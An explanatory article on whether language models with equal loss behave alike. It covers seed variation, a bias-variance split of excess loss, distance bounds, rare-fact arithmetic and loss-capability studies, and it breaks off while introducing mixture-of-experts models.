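# Do language models with similar loss behave similarly? Loss, capability and the facts that vary between training runs

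## Loss, random seeds and what it means for two models to behave alike

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers start with a neural network whose internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) are random, and adjust those numbers over billions or trillions of tokens until the network assigns high probabilities to the tokens that really came next. The loss summarizes how well this worked, as an average over a huge number of predictions. Researchers rank models by loss and use it to predict how much a bigger model will gain. But two models can have the same average for quite different reasons, so finding out how much they have in common takes experiments, with some help from mathematics.

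### Predicting the next token

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the prompt "So long and thanks for" as an example. Its illustrative model assigns probabilities of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the prompt and repeats.

To score a model, a researcher feeds it real text and looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, in units called nats. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, one with probability 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 costs 4.6. Suppose the text continues "all the fish":

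| Token that came next | Probability from the model | Surprisal (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| the | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| fish | 0.50 | 0.69 |

(The first two probabilities come from the textbook; the one for "fish" is made up.) The average, 0.59 nats per token, is called the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss, and lower is better. In practice, researchers compute it over a large body of held-out text, which is text they kept out of the training data.

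Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 1.8, meaning that on average the model did as well as if it had been choosing among 1.8 equally likely tokens. Either figure can be calculated from the other, and a change of 0.01 nats in the loss changes the perplexity by about 1%.

No model can get the loss on ordinary text down to zero, because writers have real choices about what to write next. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) splits the expected loss accordingly. With p for the true distribution of next tokens and q for the model's distribution, averaged over contexts:

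expected loss = entropy of p + KL(p‖q)

The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself. The other term, the KL divergence, is the excess loss. It measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and it is zero only when they match. If writers follow some phrase with "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, its expected loss is 0.916 nats. A perfect model's expected loss would be 0.693 nats, so the excess is 0.223 nats.

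Nobody knows p for real text, so the floor has to be estimated. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, used a floor of 0.317 nats per byte on recent web text and repeated their fits for floors from 0.260 to 0.334. That range is wide for judging how close a model is to perfect, but it matters much less for comparing two models on the same text. The floor is the same for both, so if their losses are equal, their excess losses are too.

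All of this concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting tokens in a vast body of text. The assistants people talk to have also been through later stages, usually called post-training. Jurafsky and Martin describe instruction tuning, which continues training on instructions paired with suitable responses, and alignment. Post-training has goals other than predicting ordinary text and can add further differences between models, for instance in an assistant's personality, so loss is most informative about pretrained models.

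### What a random seed changes

A training recipe fixes the architecture, the data and settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. Two runs of the same recipe can still differ because some steps use random numbers. The random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and changing it changes the starting weights and the order of the data.

A new random seed can change the training sequences themselves as well as their order. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues retrained the Pythia models, an openly published family, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They kept the data, code and settings the same. Their software shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so changing the seed changes where the text is cut and which documents are next to each other.

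Runs can differ in their starting weights and in the order of their training data, and it isn't clear which matters more. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats the two as separate sources of noise, each with its own standard deviation across runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured their effects on final loss in models of 300 million parameters, trained on a small dataset of 200 million tokens, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation was 0.0082 nats when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order did. Five runs are too few to rank figures that close, but either source alone produced nearly the full spread, which was tiny, under 1% in perplexity. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared 160-million-parameter runs that differed in only one of the two. It found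 that the influence of different kinds of training text may depend somewhat more on the order, though this result is tentative and comes from small models.

Fixing the seed does not guarantee an identical model. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total, as *Verde* (2025) explains. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result rounds back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Graphics processors split large sums among many units working in parallel, and the partial results may combine in a different order each time. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists further causes, such as software that picks the fastest algorithm at run time. It also cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the starting weights leads to a very different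 final model.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) isolated this sensitivity. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, made two copies, slightly altered the weights of one, and trained both onward with every other source of randomness held fixed. Altering a single weight early in training reliably led the copies to different solutions, but the same change later on did not. Two networks count as different solutions here if they perform about equally well but a blend of their weights has a higher loss. The study tested its language models, BERT and OLMo, in fine-tuning experiments, and it found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialised ones. The single-weight result is therefore suggestive for language-model pretraining, which the study did not measure directly.

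Two models with different weights can still behave identically. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights without changing any output. Researchers therefore have to compare outputs to find out whether two runs differ in a way a user could notice.

### Four ways to be alike

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, sort comparisons of outputs by how much detail they keep. Adapted to language models, and with a separate place for unfamiliar inputs, their scheme gives "behave alike" four possible meanings:

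- The same total score: equal loss, or equal accuracy on a test.
- The same next-token probabilities: at each point in a text, both models spread their probability over the possible tokens in the same way. KL divergence can measure the gap.
- The same answers item by item: both models get the same questions right and, on a strict reading, give the same wrong answers to the rest.
- The same behaviour on inputs unlike the training data.

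Equal total scores require the least. Imagine models A and B taking a test of 100 questions about the birthplaces of minor historical figures. Each gets 70 right, as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 60 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 20 |

The two models have the same score, but on 20 of the questions one is right and the other is wrong. Someone who asks about one of the people in those questions will get a correct answer from only one of the models.

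A and B agree on 80 questions out of 100, but some of that agreement is expected by chance. If A's correct answers were unrelated to B's, both would be right on about 49 questions and both wrong on about 9, for 58 agreements. Chance-corrected agreement subtracts this baseline from both the observed agreement and the maximum possible agreement, then divides the first result by the second, which gives (80 − 58) / (100 − 58) = 0.52. The usual version of this statistic is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

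The imaginary pair is realistic. Among the Pythia runs, van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy at a given size was generally consistent across seeds, except for two runs at the largest size whose training had visibly gone wrong. Kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. They computed kappa from the option each model picked, so two models that chose different wrong answers count as disagreeing. Models this small also get many questions wrong, and when a model is close to guessing, a new seed can easily change its choice, so larger models may well agree more.

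How much a total score varies between seeds also depends on which score is used. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes 1.3-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens, with eight seeds. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed fairly stable from seed to seed, but accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. This is somewhat at odds with the consistent accuracies in the Pythia runs, though the choice of benchmarks could explain some of the difference.

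Matching next-token probabilities are a much stricter requirement. If two models gave identical probabilities in every context, they would also be alike in all the other ways, provided the same method was used to generate text from both. Random sampling can still make even a single model answer the same question differently twice. Models that are alike in the other ways can have different probabilities. For example, one model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.51 and another 0.99. Both answer correctly if the program always picks the most probable token, but the surprisal is 0.67 nats for the first and 0.01 for the second.

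Models should be compared on unfamiliar inputs separately, because agreement on one set of inputs may only show that those inputs were easy. Klabunde and colleagues warn that inputs from outside the training distribution tend to amplify differences between models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues saw this in language models that differed only in seed, whose predictions diverged more on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and formal mathematical proofs than on ordinary web text.

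All four meanings concern outputs, not internal representations. Some researchers argue that models also come to represent the world in similar ways internally, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) reports.

### Betker's claim

In a short blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, James Betker (2023) gives the boldest answer to how alike models end up. He wrote that he had trained a great many generative models during nearly a year at OpenAI and was struck by the similarities between the runs. In his view, pretty much any model trained on the same dataset for long enough "converges to the same point". The architecture, the settings and the method of adjusting the weights, he says, affect only how efficiently a developer gets there. He argues that the name "ChatGPT" or "Claude" therefore refers to a dataset and not to a set of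 weights.

Betker's claim requires enough weights and enough training time, but he doesn't say how much of either is enough. This makes the claim hard to refute, since a defender can always reply that two differing models were too small or stopped training too early. He also doesn't explain in what sense models reach "the same point". His concrete examples come from image generation. He reports that diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, produce the same images whether they use one common architecture or another, and that models that generate an image piece by piece in sequence produce the same images as diffusion models. He mentions that models also learn which words people commonly write, but he doesn't compare any text models. The post is an experienced practitioner's observation, without measurements or a controlled experiment.

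A few months later, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested part of the image claim in a controlled experiment, reported in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*. They trained different diffusion models on the same collection of small photographs, gave them all the same starting noise, and counted how often two models turned it into near-copies of one image. The models matched when the training set was small, because they had memorised it, and they also matched when it was large and the images they produced were new. Architecture and training procedure made little difference, much as Betker had said.

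Two older kinds of image generator, GANs and VAEs, did not match in this way. Zhang and colleagues take that as a sign that those models fail to capture the underlying distribution of images. That inference seems too quick, because two GANs could produce the same range of pictures but generate each picture from different noise, and this test would count them as different.

The diffusion result therefore supports Betker within one family of image models, but extending it to text requires further argument. The closest equivalent to giving two image models the same noise is giving two language models the same context and comparing their next-token probabilities. A specific fact, such as a birthplace that appears a few times in the training data, is harder to converge on than the general look of a photograph.

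Betker's claim covers changes of architecture and training method, so it should hold most easily for two runs that differ only in their seed. A kappa of 0.5 between such runs is some evidence against it. Too little training is not an obvious explanation for the disagreement, because these Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens and a common rule of thumb recommends around 8 billion for the largest of them. Their small size might explain it, since the largest had 410 million parameters.

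## What equal loss guarantees and what it leaves open

Betker has to be right if two models' losses both reach the entropy of the text. Both models then match the true distribution, so they give identical probabilities in every context that the text contains. No real model is known to have reached that loss, so the practical question is how much two models can differ when their losses are equal but well above the entropy.

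The loss is H(p) + KL(p‖q), where p is the true distribution, H(p) is its entropy and q is the model's distribution. Two models with equal loss are equally far from p, but they need not be close to each other, just as two towns ten kilometres from a third can be side by side or twenty kilometres apart.

### Shared error and variation between runs

Take several runs of one recipe and look at a single context, where run i gives token x the probability qᵢ(x). To find a centre for these predictions, average the logarithms of the probabilities over the runs and exponentiate the result. This gives the geometric mean for each token. The geometric means add up to some number Z, which is at most 1, and dividing by Z turns them into a proper distribution, g. Writing "avg" for the average over runs:

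avg ln qᵢ(x) = ln g(x) + ln Z

Putting this into the average excess loss gives:

avg KL(p‖qᵢ) = Σ p(x) [ln p(x) − avg ln qᵢ(x)] = KL(p‖g) − ln Z

The same line holds with any other distribution in place of p. With g in that place, KL(g‖g) is zero, so avg KL(g‖qᵢ) = −ln Z. The average excess loss therefore splits exactly in two:

avg KL(p‖qᵢ) = KL(p‖g) + avg KL(g‖qᵢ)

KL(p‖g) is the shared error, which remains after averaging cancels the differences between runs. The other term, avg KL(g‖qᵢ), is the variation between runs. This split holds in every context, and therefore on average over a text, regardless of how the models learned.

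Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof of this decomposition for a family of loss functions that includes squared error and cross-entropy. In Pfau's terms, the entropy is noise, the shared error is bias and the variation is variance. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proves that a clean split allows only one centre, which for cross-entropy is the geometric mean. With an ordinary average, the leftover term would depend on p, so it would no longer measure only how the runs differ.

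Suppose again that writers follow some phrase with "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time. Here are three possible pairs of runs:

| Probability of "tea" in the two runs | Average excess loss (nats) | Shared error | Variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |

Every run in the last two rows has a loss of 0.916 nats. When both runs give "tea" a probability of 0.8, their errors are the same, and averaging them changes nothing. When one gives 0.8 and the other 0.2, their errors cancel and g is exactly right.

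Neither part of the split can be negative, so the variation cannot exceed the average excess loss. Runs must therefore behave similarly when the excess loss is low enough. At higher excess loss, however, the variation can rise while the loss falls. From the top row to the bottom row, the excess loss falls from 0.511 to 0.223 nats while the variation rises from 0 to 0.223. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports a similar pattern in real training, where Pythia runs diverged for a period early on while their loss kept falling.

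Measuring the variation doesn't require knowing the entropy, H(p). The loss of g is H(p) + KL(p‖g), and subtracting this from the average loss of the individual runs leaves only the variation. *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022) states the same identity for ensembles, which are groups of models that make a joint prediction. The loss of an ensemble that averages log-probabilities is the average loss of its members minus the variation.

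The figures in *Pre-training under infinite compute* allow this calculation for small language models. The paper's ensembles average the models' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, and this produces exactly g. A single model with 300 million parameters, trained for 16 passes over 200 million tokens, had a loss of 3.57 nats. As more such models are added to an ensemble, its loss approaches an estimated limit of 3.34 nats. The variation was therefore about 0.23 nats, although the losses of single runs typically differed by only about 0.01 nats.

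The 0.23 nats of variation between runs was about a seventh of the estimated excess loss, and the runs shared the rest. The estimate comes from extrapolating the study's loss curves to unlimited data, where they level off between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. If the models became perfect in that limit, this would be the entropy of text, and the excess loss would be 1.6 or 1.7 nats. Models that see fresh text throughout training might vary less.

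The study also found that the best settings for a large ensemble differed from those for a single model. More passes through the data and less weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27. No setting in the search took a single model below 3.57, so the variation under the new settings must have been at least 0.30 nats. However, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that a change that makes models more diverse often changes their other errors too, so the ensemble may end up no better.

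*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) uses a similar comparison with an average to prove that independently trained models must agree under certain conditions. In the basic case, the models predict a number and the loss is squared error. Suppose two models predict 3 and 7 and the truth is 4. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5, while the average prediction of 5 has a squared error of 1. Averaging the predictions therefore reduces the error by 4, which is a quarter of the squared difference between them, and this ratio is the same whatever the truth is. Two models can disagree a lot only if averaging their predictions would reduce the error a lot. The paper derives bounds on the disagreement for four training methods. For one of them, training neural networks with a search over architectures, the disagreement goes to zero as the size of the architecture grows.

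In language models, a flattening loss curve is weak evidence that runs agree. Two networks with averaged logits amount to one network of twice the size, so by the same argument they must already be close if no bigger network could do much better. But the curve shows only the loss that training reaches, and a bigger network may be capable of a lower one. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the projected loss of single models levelled off at 3.43 nats as they grew, yet an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss.

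### A bound on the distance between two models

KL divergences are hard to picture. The total variation distance between two distributions is simpler: it is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It goes from 0, for identical predictions, to 1, for predictions with no token in common. For the runs that gave "tea" 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.6. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, connects the two measures:

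TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q) / 2)

Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two models is at most the sum of their distances from p. If d₁ and d₂ are their excess losses, then on average over the contexts in the text:

average TV(q₁, q₂) ≤ √(d₁/2) + √(d₂/2)

(Averaging over contexts is safe here because an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average.)

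If each model has an excess loss of 0.02 nats, the bound is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Programs sampling from the two models could then pick the same token at least four times in five, provided they shared random numbers in a suitable way. If each excess loss is 0.5 nats, the bound is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which holds for any two models.

The split of the excess loss leads to a slightly tighter bound. For two runs, Z is the sum of √(q₁(x)q₂(x)) over all tokens, a standard measure of how much two distributions overlap, and from this it follows that:

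average TV(q₁, q₂) ≤ √(1 − exp(−(d₁ + d₂)))

This bound is 0.198 when each model has an excess loss of 0.02 nats, and 0.80 when each has 0.5 nats. It always stays below 1, but at 1.6 nats each, roughly where the 300-million-parameter models seem to have been, it is 0.98, which is too close to 1 to be useful in practice.

The measured variation gives a better answer for those models. In the bound, twice the variation between the two runs can replace d₁ + d₂. The ensemble's remaining gains shrank roughly in proportion to the number of members, which suggests that combining two runs captures about half of the 0.23 nats. The average total variation distance between two runs would then be at most about 0.45, so models with practically the same loss could still disagree a lot.

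Calculating the Pinsker bound from losses alone requires an estimate of the entropy, and small errors in that estimate matter. Suppose two models' losses equal the estimated entropy, but the true entropy is 0.07 nats lower, which is the width of the range from 1.89 to 1.96. The bound is then 0.37 instead of 0. Because the bound uses a square root, it is most sensitive to these errors when the losses are close to the entropy, which is also where it would be most useful.

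The bound also doesn't apply to the KL divergence between the two models, which has no upper limit. Suppose some token never follows a certain phrase. One model gives it a probability of 0.01, the other gives it 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and both are otherwise perfect. Their excess losses in that context are 0.01 nats and practically zero, but the KL divergence from the first model to the second is about 2.25 nats, and it keeps growing without limit as the second model's probability approaches zero. This happens because excess loss weights each token by how often it occurs in real text, while the KL divergence weights it by how often one of the models would produce it.

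A small distance also doesn't guarantee the same answer. If one model gives "tea" a probability of 0.51 and the other gives it 0.49, each has an excess loss of only 0.0002 nats in the even case above. But a program that always picks the most probable token will write "tea" with the first model and "coffee" with the second.

These bounds all apply to averages over the test text, so they are weaker for rarer kinds of input. If a kind of context accounts for a fraction f of the tokens, an average excess loss of d allows an excess of up to d/f on those tokens. With d at 0.02 nats and f at one in a thousand, that is 20 nats, enough for a model's predictions there to be badly wrong. Equal loss implies nothing about inputs that never occur in the test text, so two models can match on every web page in the test set and behave quite differently on a game notation that none of the pages contain.

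### The arithmetic of facts

Specific facts are a case where f is tiny. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a model knows 10,000 minor facts, that each comes up once per 100 million tokens, and that knowing a fact saves 7 nats when it does. A saving of 7 nats is what a model gains by going from a probability of about 0.001 for the right token to near certainty. The total effect on the loss is:

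10,000 × 7 / 100,000,000 = 0.0007 nats per token

That is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of loss between seeds in the 300-million-parameter models, so one model could have learned all 10,000 facts and another none of them without any visible difference in loss. The second model could even offset the difference by predicting other tokens better. If one token in twenty is a comma, an improvement of 0.014 nats per comma would be enough.

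A test set of ordinary size would contain few of these facts. *Pre-training under infinite compute* computed its losses on about 4 million held-out tokens. Each of the 10,000 facts has about a 4% chance of appearing in a text of that length, so only around 400 would appear.

Suppose there are 20,000 equally common facts of this kind. Model A knows one half, model B knows the other half, and they are alike in every other respect. Not knowing 10,000 facts adds the same 0.0007 nats to each model's loss, so their losses are equal. On a quiz about all 20,000 facts, both would score 50%, but each would get right exactly the questions the other got wrong. Their chance-corrected agreement would be −1, the lowest possible value when both models score 50%. With the same loss, their agreement would be 1 if they had learned the same half, and about 0 if each had learned a random half.

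The distance bound doesn't rule out this case, since A and B satisfy it easily. Their predictions differ almost completely on the 20,000 facts, but those facts come up at only one token in 5,000, so the average total variation distance is about 0.0002. By any measure that averages over ordinary text, A and B are nearly the same model, yet they give different answers when asked for one of these facts, such as the birthplace of a minor historical figure.

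Real facts are not equally common, and a model can learn a fact only partially. Missing a common fact raises loss more than missing a rare one, so any large gap in a model's knowledge of common facts would show up in its loss. The arithmetic shows only that models with equal loss can differ in which rare facts they learn. Experiments are needed to test whether separate training runs do.

### When disagreement equals error

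The split of the excess loss applies to probabilities. Heskes proves that no equally clean split exists when each model gives a single answer and is scored by the share of answers it gets wrong. If two models each get a share e of the questions wrong, all that follows directly is that they disagree on a share between 0 and 2e.

In practice, disagreement can fall at a surprisingly regular place within that range. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers and counted how often the two gave different labels to the same new picture. In one experiment they used 10,000 training pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and averaged the results over 100 models:

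| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.098 |
| Order of the data | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.101 |
| Training pictures | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.049 |
| Training pictures and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.044 |

Two runs disagreed about as often as each was wrong. Jiang and colleagues had expected runs trained on the same pictures to disagree much less than runs trained on different ones, but when only the seed differed, the disagreement rate was just a few percentage points lower. Counting disagreements requires no correct labels, so a developer could estimate a model's error rate on new data by training it twice.

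Jiang and colleagues' explanation depends on calibration. Each run's label for a picture can be counted as a vote. The votes of a very large number of runs are calibrated if, among all the pictures that a share q of the runs labels "cat", a share q really are cats. Jiang and colleagues prove that when the votes are calibrated, the share of pictures on which two runs disagree equals, on average, the share that one run gets wrong.

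The proof is short when there are only two labels, "cat" and "dog". Take all the pictures that a share q of the runs label "cat". Two runs picked at random disagree on such a picture with probability 2q(1 − q). Calibration means that a share q of these pictures are cats, so the true label in effect behaves like the vote of one more run. A random run is wrong with probability 1 − q on the cats and q on the dogs, so its expected error is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q). If 80% of runs vote "cat", for example, the disagreement and the error are both 32%. The same argument applies to every value of q, so it covers all the pictures.

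Disagreement and error need not be equal on any single picture. The runs disagree more often than they are wrong on some pictures and less often on others, but the differences cancel out. With more than two labels, the weaker condition of calibration averaged over the labels is enough. If the votes are not perfectly calibrated, the calibration error in the table is an upper limit on the gap between disagreement and error. This limit is loose, since for runs that differed only in their starting weights it was 0.098 and the actual gap was 0.030. The theorem concerns averages over many runs, and Jiang and colleagues could not fully explain why single pairs of runs came so close to equality.

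In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) argue that the calibration condition is so strong that the result follows from it almost immediately. The expected disagreement is the error rate that the votes predict, and calibration amounts to assuming that this prediction is right. They also call the method circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the correct labels, and anyone who has the labels can compute the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after reading a draft of the criticism.

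Kirsch and Gal then tested whether calibration can be assumed. They trained 25 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new CIFAR-10 pictures and on a related collection that includes pictures from another source. Calibration got worse on both sets as they included pictures on which the classifiers disagreed more, and it was worse overall on the related collection. Calibration is thus least reliable for unfamiliar or difficult inputs, where an estimate of the error would be most useful. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. Kirsch and Gal accept that this pattern is real but say the calibration measures do not explain it.

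These were all image classifiers. Next-token prediction differs because there is often no single right answer. Suppose every run gives "tea" 0.51 and "coffee" 0.49 after a phrase that writers complete either way equally often. If each run answers with its most probable token, they all answer "tea", so they never disagree but are wrong half the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the unanimous vote for "tea" is badly calibrated. But it does mean that the equality should fail on ordinary text, where much of the error comes from writers' free choices.

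Questions with one correct answer are a better fit. In the imaginary birthplace quiz, A and B each got 30 of the 100 questions wrong. They both missed 20 of them, and on another 20 only one was right. If they gave different wrong answers to half of the questions they both missed, they would disagree on 30 questions in total, which matches their error rate. That much disagreement would be ordinary for the image classifiers. Two models with this error rate could disagree much less only if they made mostly the same mistakes.

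## Whether equal loss means equal capability

Researchers measure a capability by a total score over many test items, so two models could have the same score while knowing different facts. Several studies find that models with equal loss have matching total scores, even when one is many times bigger. Other studies have found pairs with equal loss and clearly different scores. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the training data, or from testing models only after further training. The results for mixture-of-experts models are harder to explain in these ways.

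### One curve for models of different sizes

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens and gave every checkpoint twelve tests, including trivia, reading comprehension, exam questions and mathematical word problems. For each test, they plotted score against loss, and the points from all three models fell on the same curve. A small model late in training scored about the same as a large model early in training when their losses were equal.

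This result could have been different, because the average loss over trillions of tokens need not track the loss on a few thousand answers. Du and colleagues also trained 28 more models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens, to test whether the pattern held for finished models as well as checkpoints. The results for these models also mostly fell on a shared curve.

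On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the correlation between loss and score was −0.994. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a correlation over a wide range of losses mostly shows that models with lower loss score higher. If scores rose steadily from 10% to 60% as the loss fell, and one model always scored 3 percentage points higher than another at the same loss, the correlation would still be about −0.995. The plots are better evidence, because Du and colleagues could not tell the models' points apart on them. That rules out large gaps, but perhaps not gaps of one or two percentage points.

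Some of the agreement is also trivial. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, all three models scored near 25%, as expected from guessing, until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. A second exam and two sets of word problems had nearly the same threshold. Two models that are both guessing will have equal scores however much they differ in other ways. The 28 extra models were all close to guessing on these four tests, so their agreement there is little evidence that equal loss means equal capability.

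Du and colleagues found one exception when they read figures for Meta's LLaMA models off the plots in the original paper. The 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss, but only during the first 10% of its training tokens. They suspect that smoothing in the published plots caused the difference.

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) extend the single curve to models trained on the same text many times. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on samples of one corpus, Dolma-3. Some runs used only fresh text, others repeated their sample, and others added paraphrases that a small language model had written in styles such as question lists and tables. Average accuracy on five benchmarks followed one curve against held-out loss, regardless of method or model size. For tests too hard for models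 this small, such as programming, they measured the loss on the correct answers instead, and that average also followed one curve. They conclude that held-out loss is enough to predict capability. Their evidence supports this for averages over several tasks in small models trained on one corpus or paraphrases of it.

### What changes when the data changes

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed the corpus and much else besides. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from models of about 400 million parameters that they trained themselves and others from published models. They measured capability by the loss on the correct answer to each test question, which changes smoothly even while a small model is still picking the wrong option. For any one recipe, this test loss followed the loss on general text along a curve:

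test loss ≈ K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ is the lowest loss that models trained on the given data can reach on the general text, E₂ is the lowest they can reach on the test, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. Two models on the same curve with the same general loss also have the same test loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore looked for changes that would move a model onto a different curve.

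Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and removing duplicate documents from one collection moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, had a minor effect. Replacing a transformer with Mamba had very little effect, although the transformer is the standard design for language models and Mamba processes text differently. Model size, the length of text a model can take in and the training settings tested made no visible difference.

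Some of their individual results show how much the data can matter at equal loss. The four models below have 417 or 421 million parameters, and each had seen about 8 billion tokens. General loss is the average over five collections of text, and the other columns give the loss on correct answers:

| Architecture | Training data | General loss | ARC-Easy | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
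| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 5.73 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 6.25 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 5.27 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.94 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 6.34 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 3.73 |

FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational value, and C4 is a broader sample of the web. The two Llama models have the same general loss, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu is better at ARC-Easy, which contains school science questions. The one trained on C4 is better at HellaSwag and PIQA, which are about everyday situations. The largest gap is on MMLU, but it may have little to do with knowledge. In MMLU's usual format the answer is one of four letters, and a model that gave each letter a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 nats. All four models have a higher loss than that, so the MMLU column may mainly measure how much probability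 each one gives to the four letters combined.

The general losses match only on this mixture of text. On C4 text alone, the Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a loss of 3.66 and the one trained on C4 has a loss of 3.17. On FineWeb-Edu text, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu has the lower loss, 2.90 compared with 3.31. Whether two models trained on different data have equal loss therefore depends on the test text, and no choice of text is neutral. For models trained on the same data, the obvious choice is held-out text from that data.

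Loss per token can also mislead when models use different tokenizers. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.80 nats per token and averages 4 bytes per token, while another has a loss of 3.15 and averages 4.5 bytes. Both have a loss of 0.70 nats per byte, so they predict the text equally well, although the second looks worse per token. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a per-byte measure when they compared tokenizers. The threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found is a per-token figure for their own corpus and tokenizer, so it would not carry over to other models.

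The table also shows that models with different architectures can differ on a single task despite equal loss. When both were trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy was 0.46 nats lower than Llama's, although both had a loss of 2.90 on held-out FineWeb-Edu text. That gap is nearly as large as the 0.52 nats between the two Llama models trained on different data. However, Llama was slightly ahead when both were trained on C4, and with a third training set, Llama led at this size and Mamba at a smaller one. The gaps look more like scatter, some of which could come from the random seed, than a consistent advantage for either architecture. Equal loss on the same data seems to predict average scores well but scores on single tasks less reliably.

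A few recipes departed from the shared curve, including those of some published Llama models. This may be because these models use the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them, though Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also cite an experiment by Saunshi and colleagues in which models that gained layers during training had a markedly different relation between perplexity and accuracy.

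Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the general pattern the "perplexity-capability correspondence". In their version, models with the same perplexity and pretraining data have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. They take the correspondence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues and assume it holds, so their study adds little independent support. They need the assumption because they choose between model designs by training models of only 4 to 268 million parameters. Models that small fail most interesting tests, so a lower loss counts as progress only if loss is a good proxy for capability.

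Lourie and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably as models grow. This is compatible with the correspondence between loss and capability, because models with equal loss can have equal scores even if nobody can predict those scores in advance.

### Facts and reasoning in mixture-of-experts models

The GPT, Llama and Mamba models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe are all dense, meaning that they use all their weights on every token. The researchers thought the architectures they covered were varied enough that others were unlikely to behave differently, but many leading models have a mixture-of-experts design. In these models, each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore have many more weights in total than it uses on any one token. The weights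 it uses on a token are called its active parameters.

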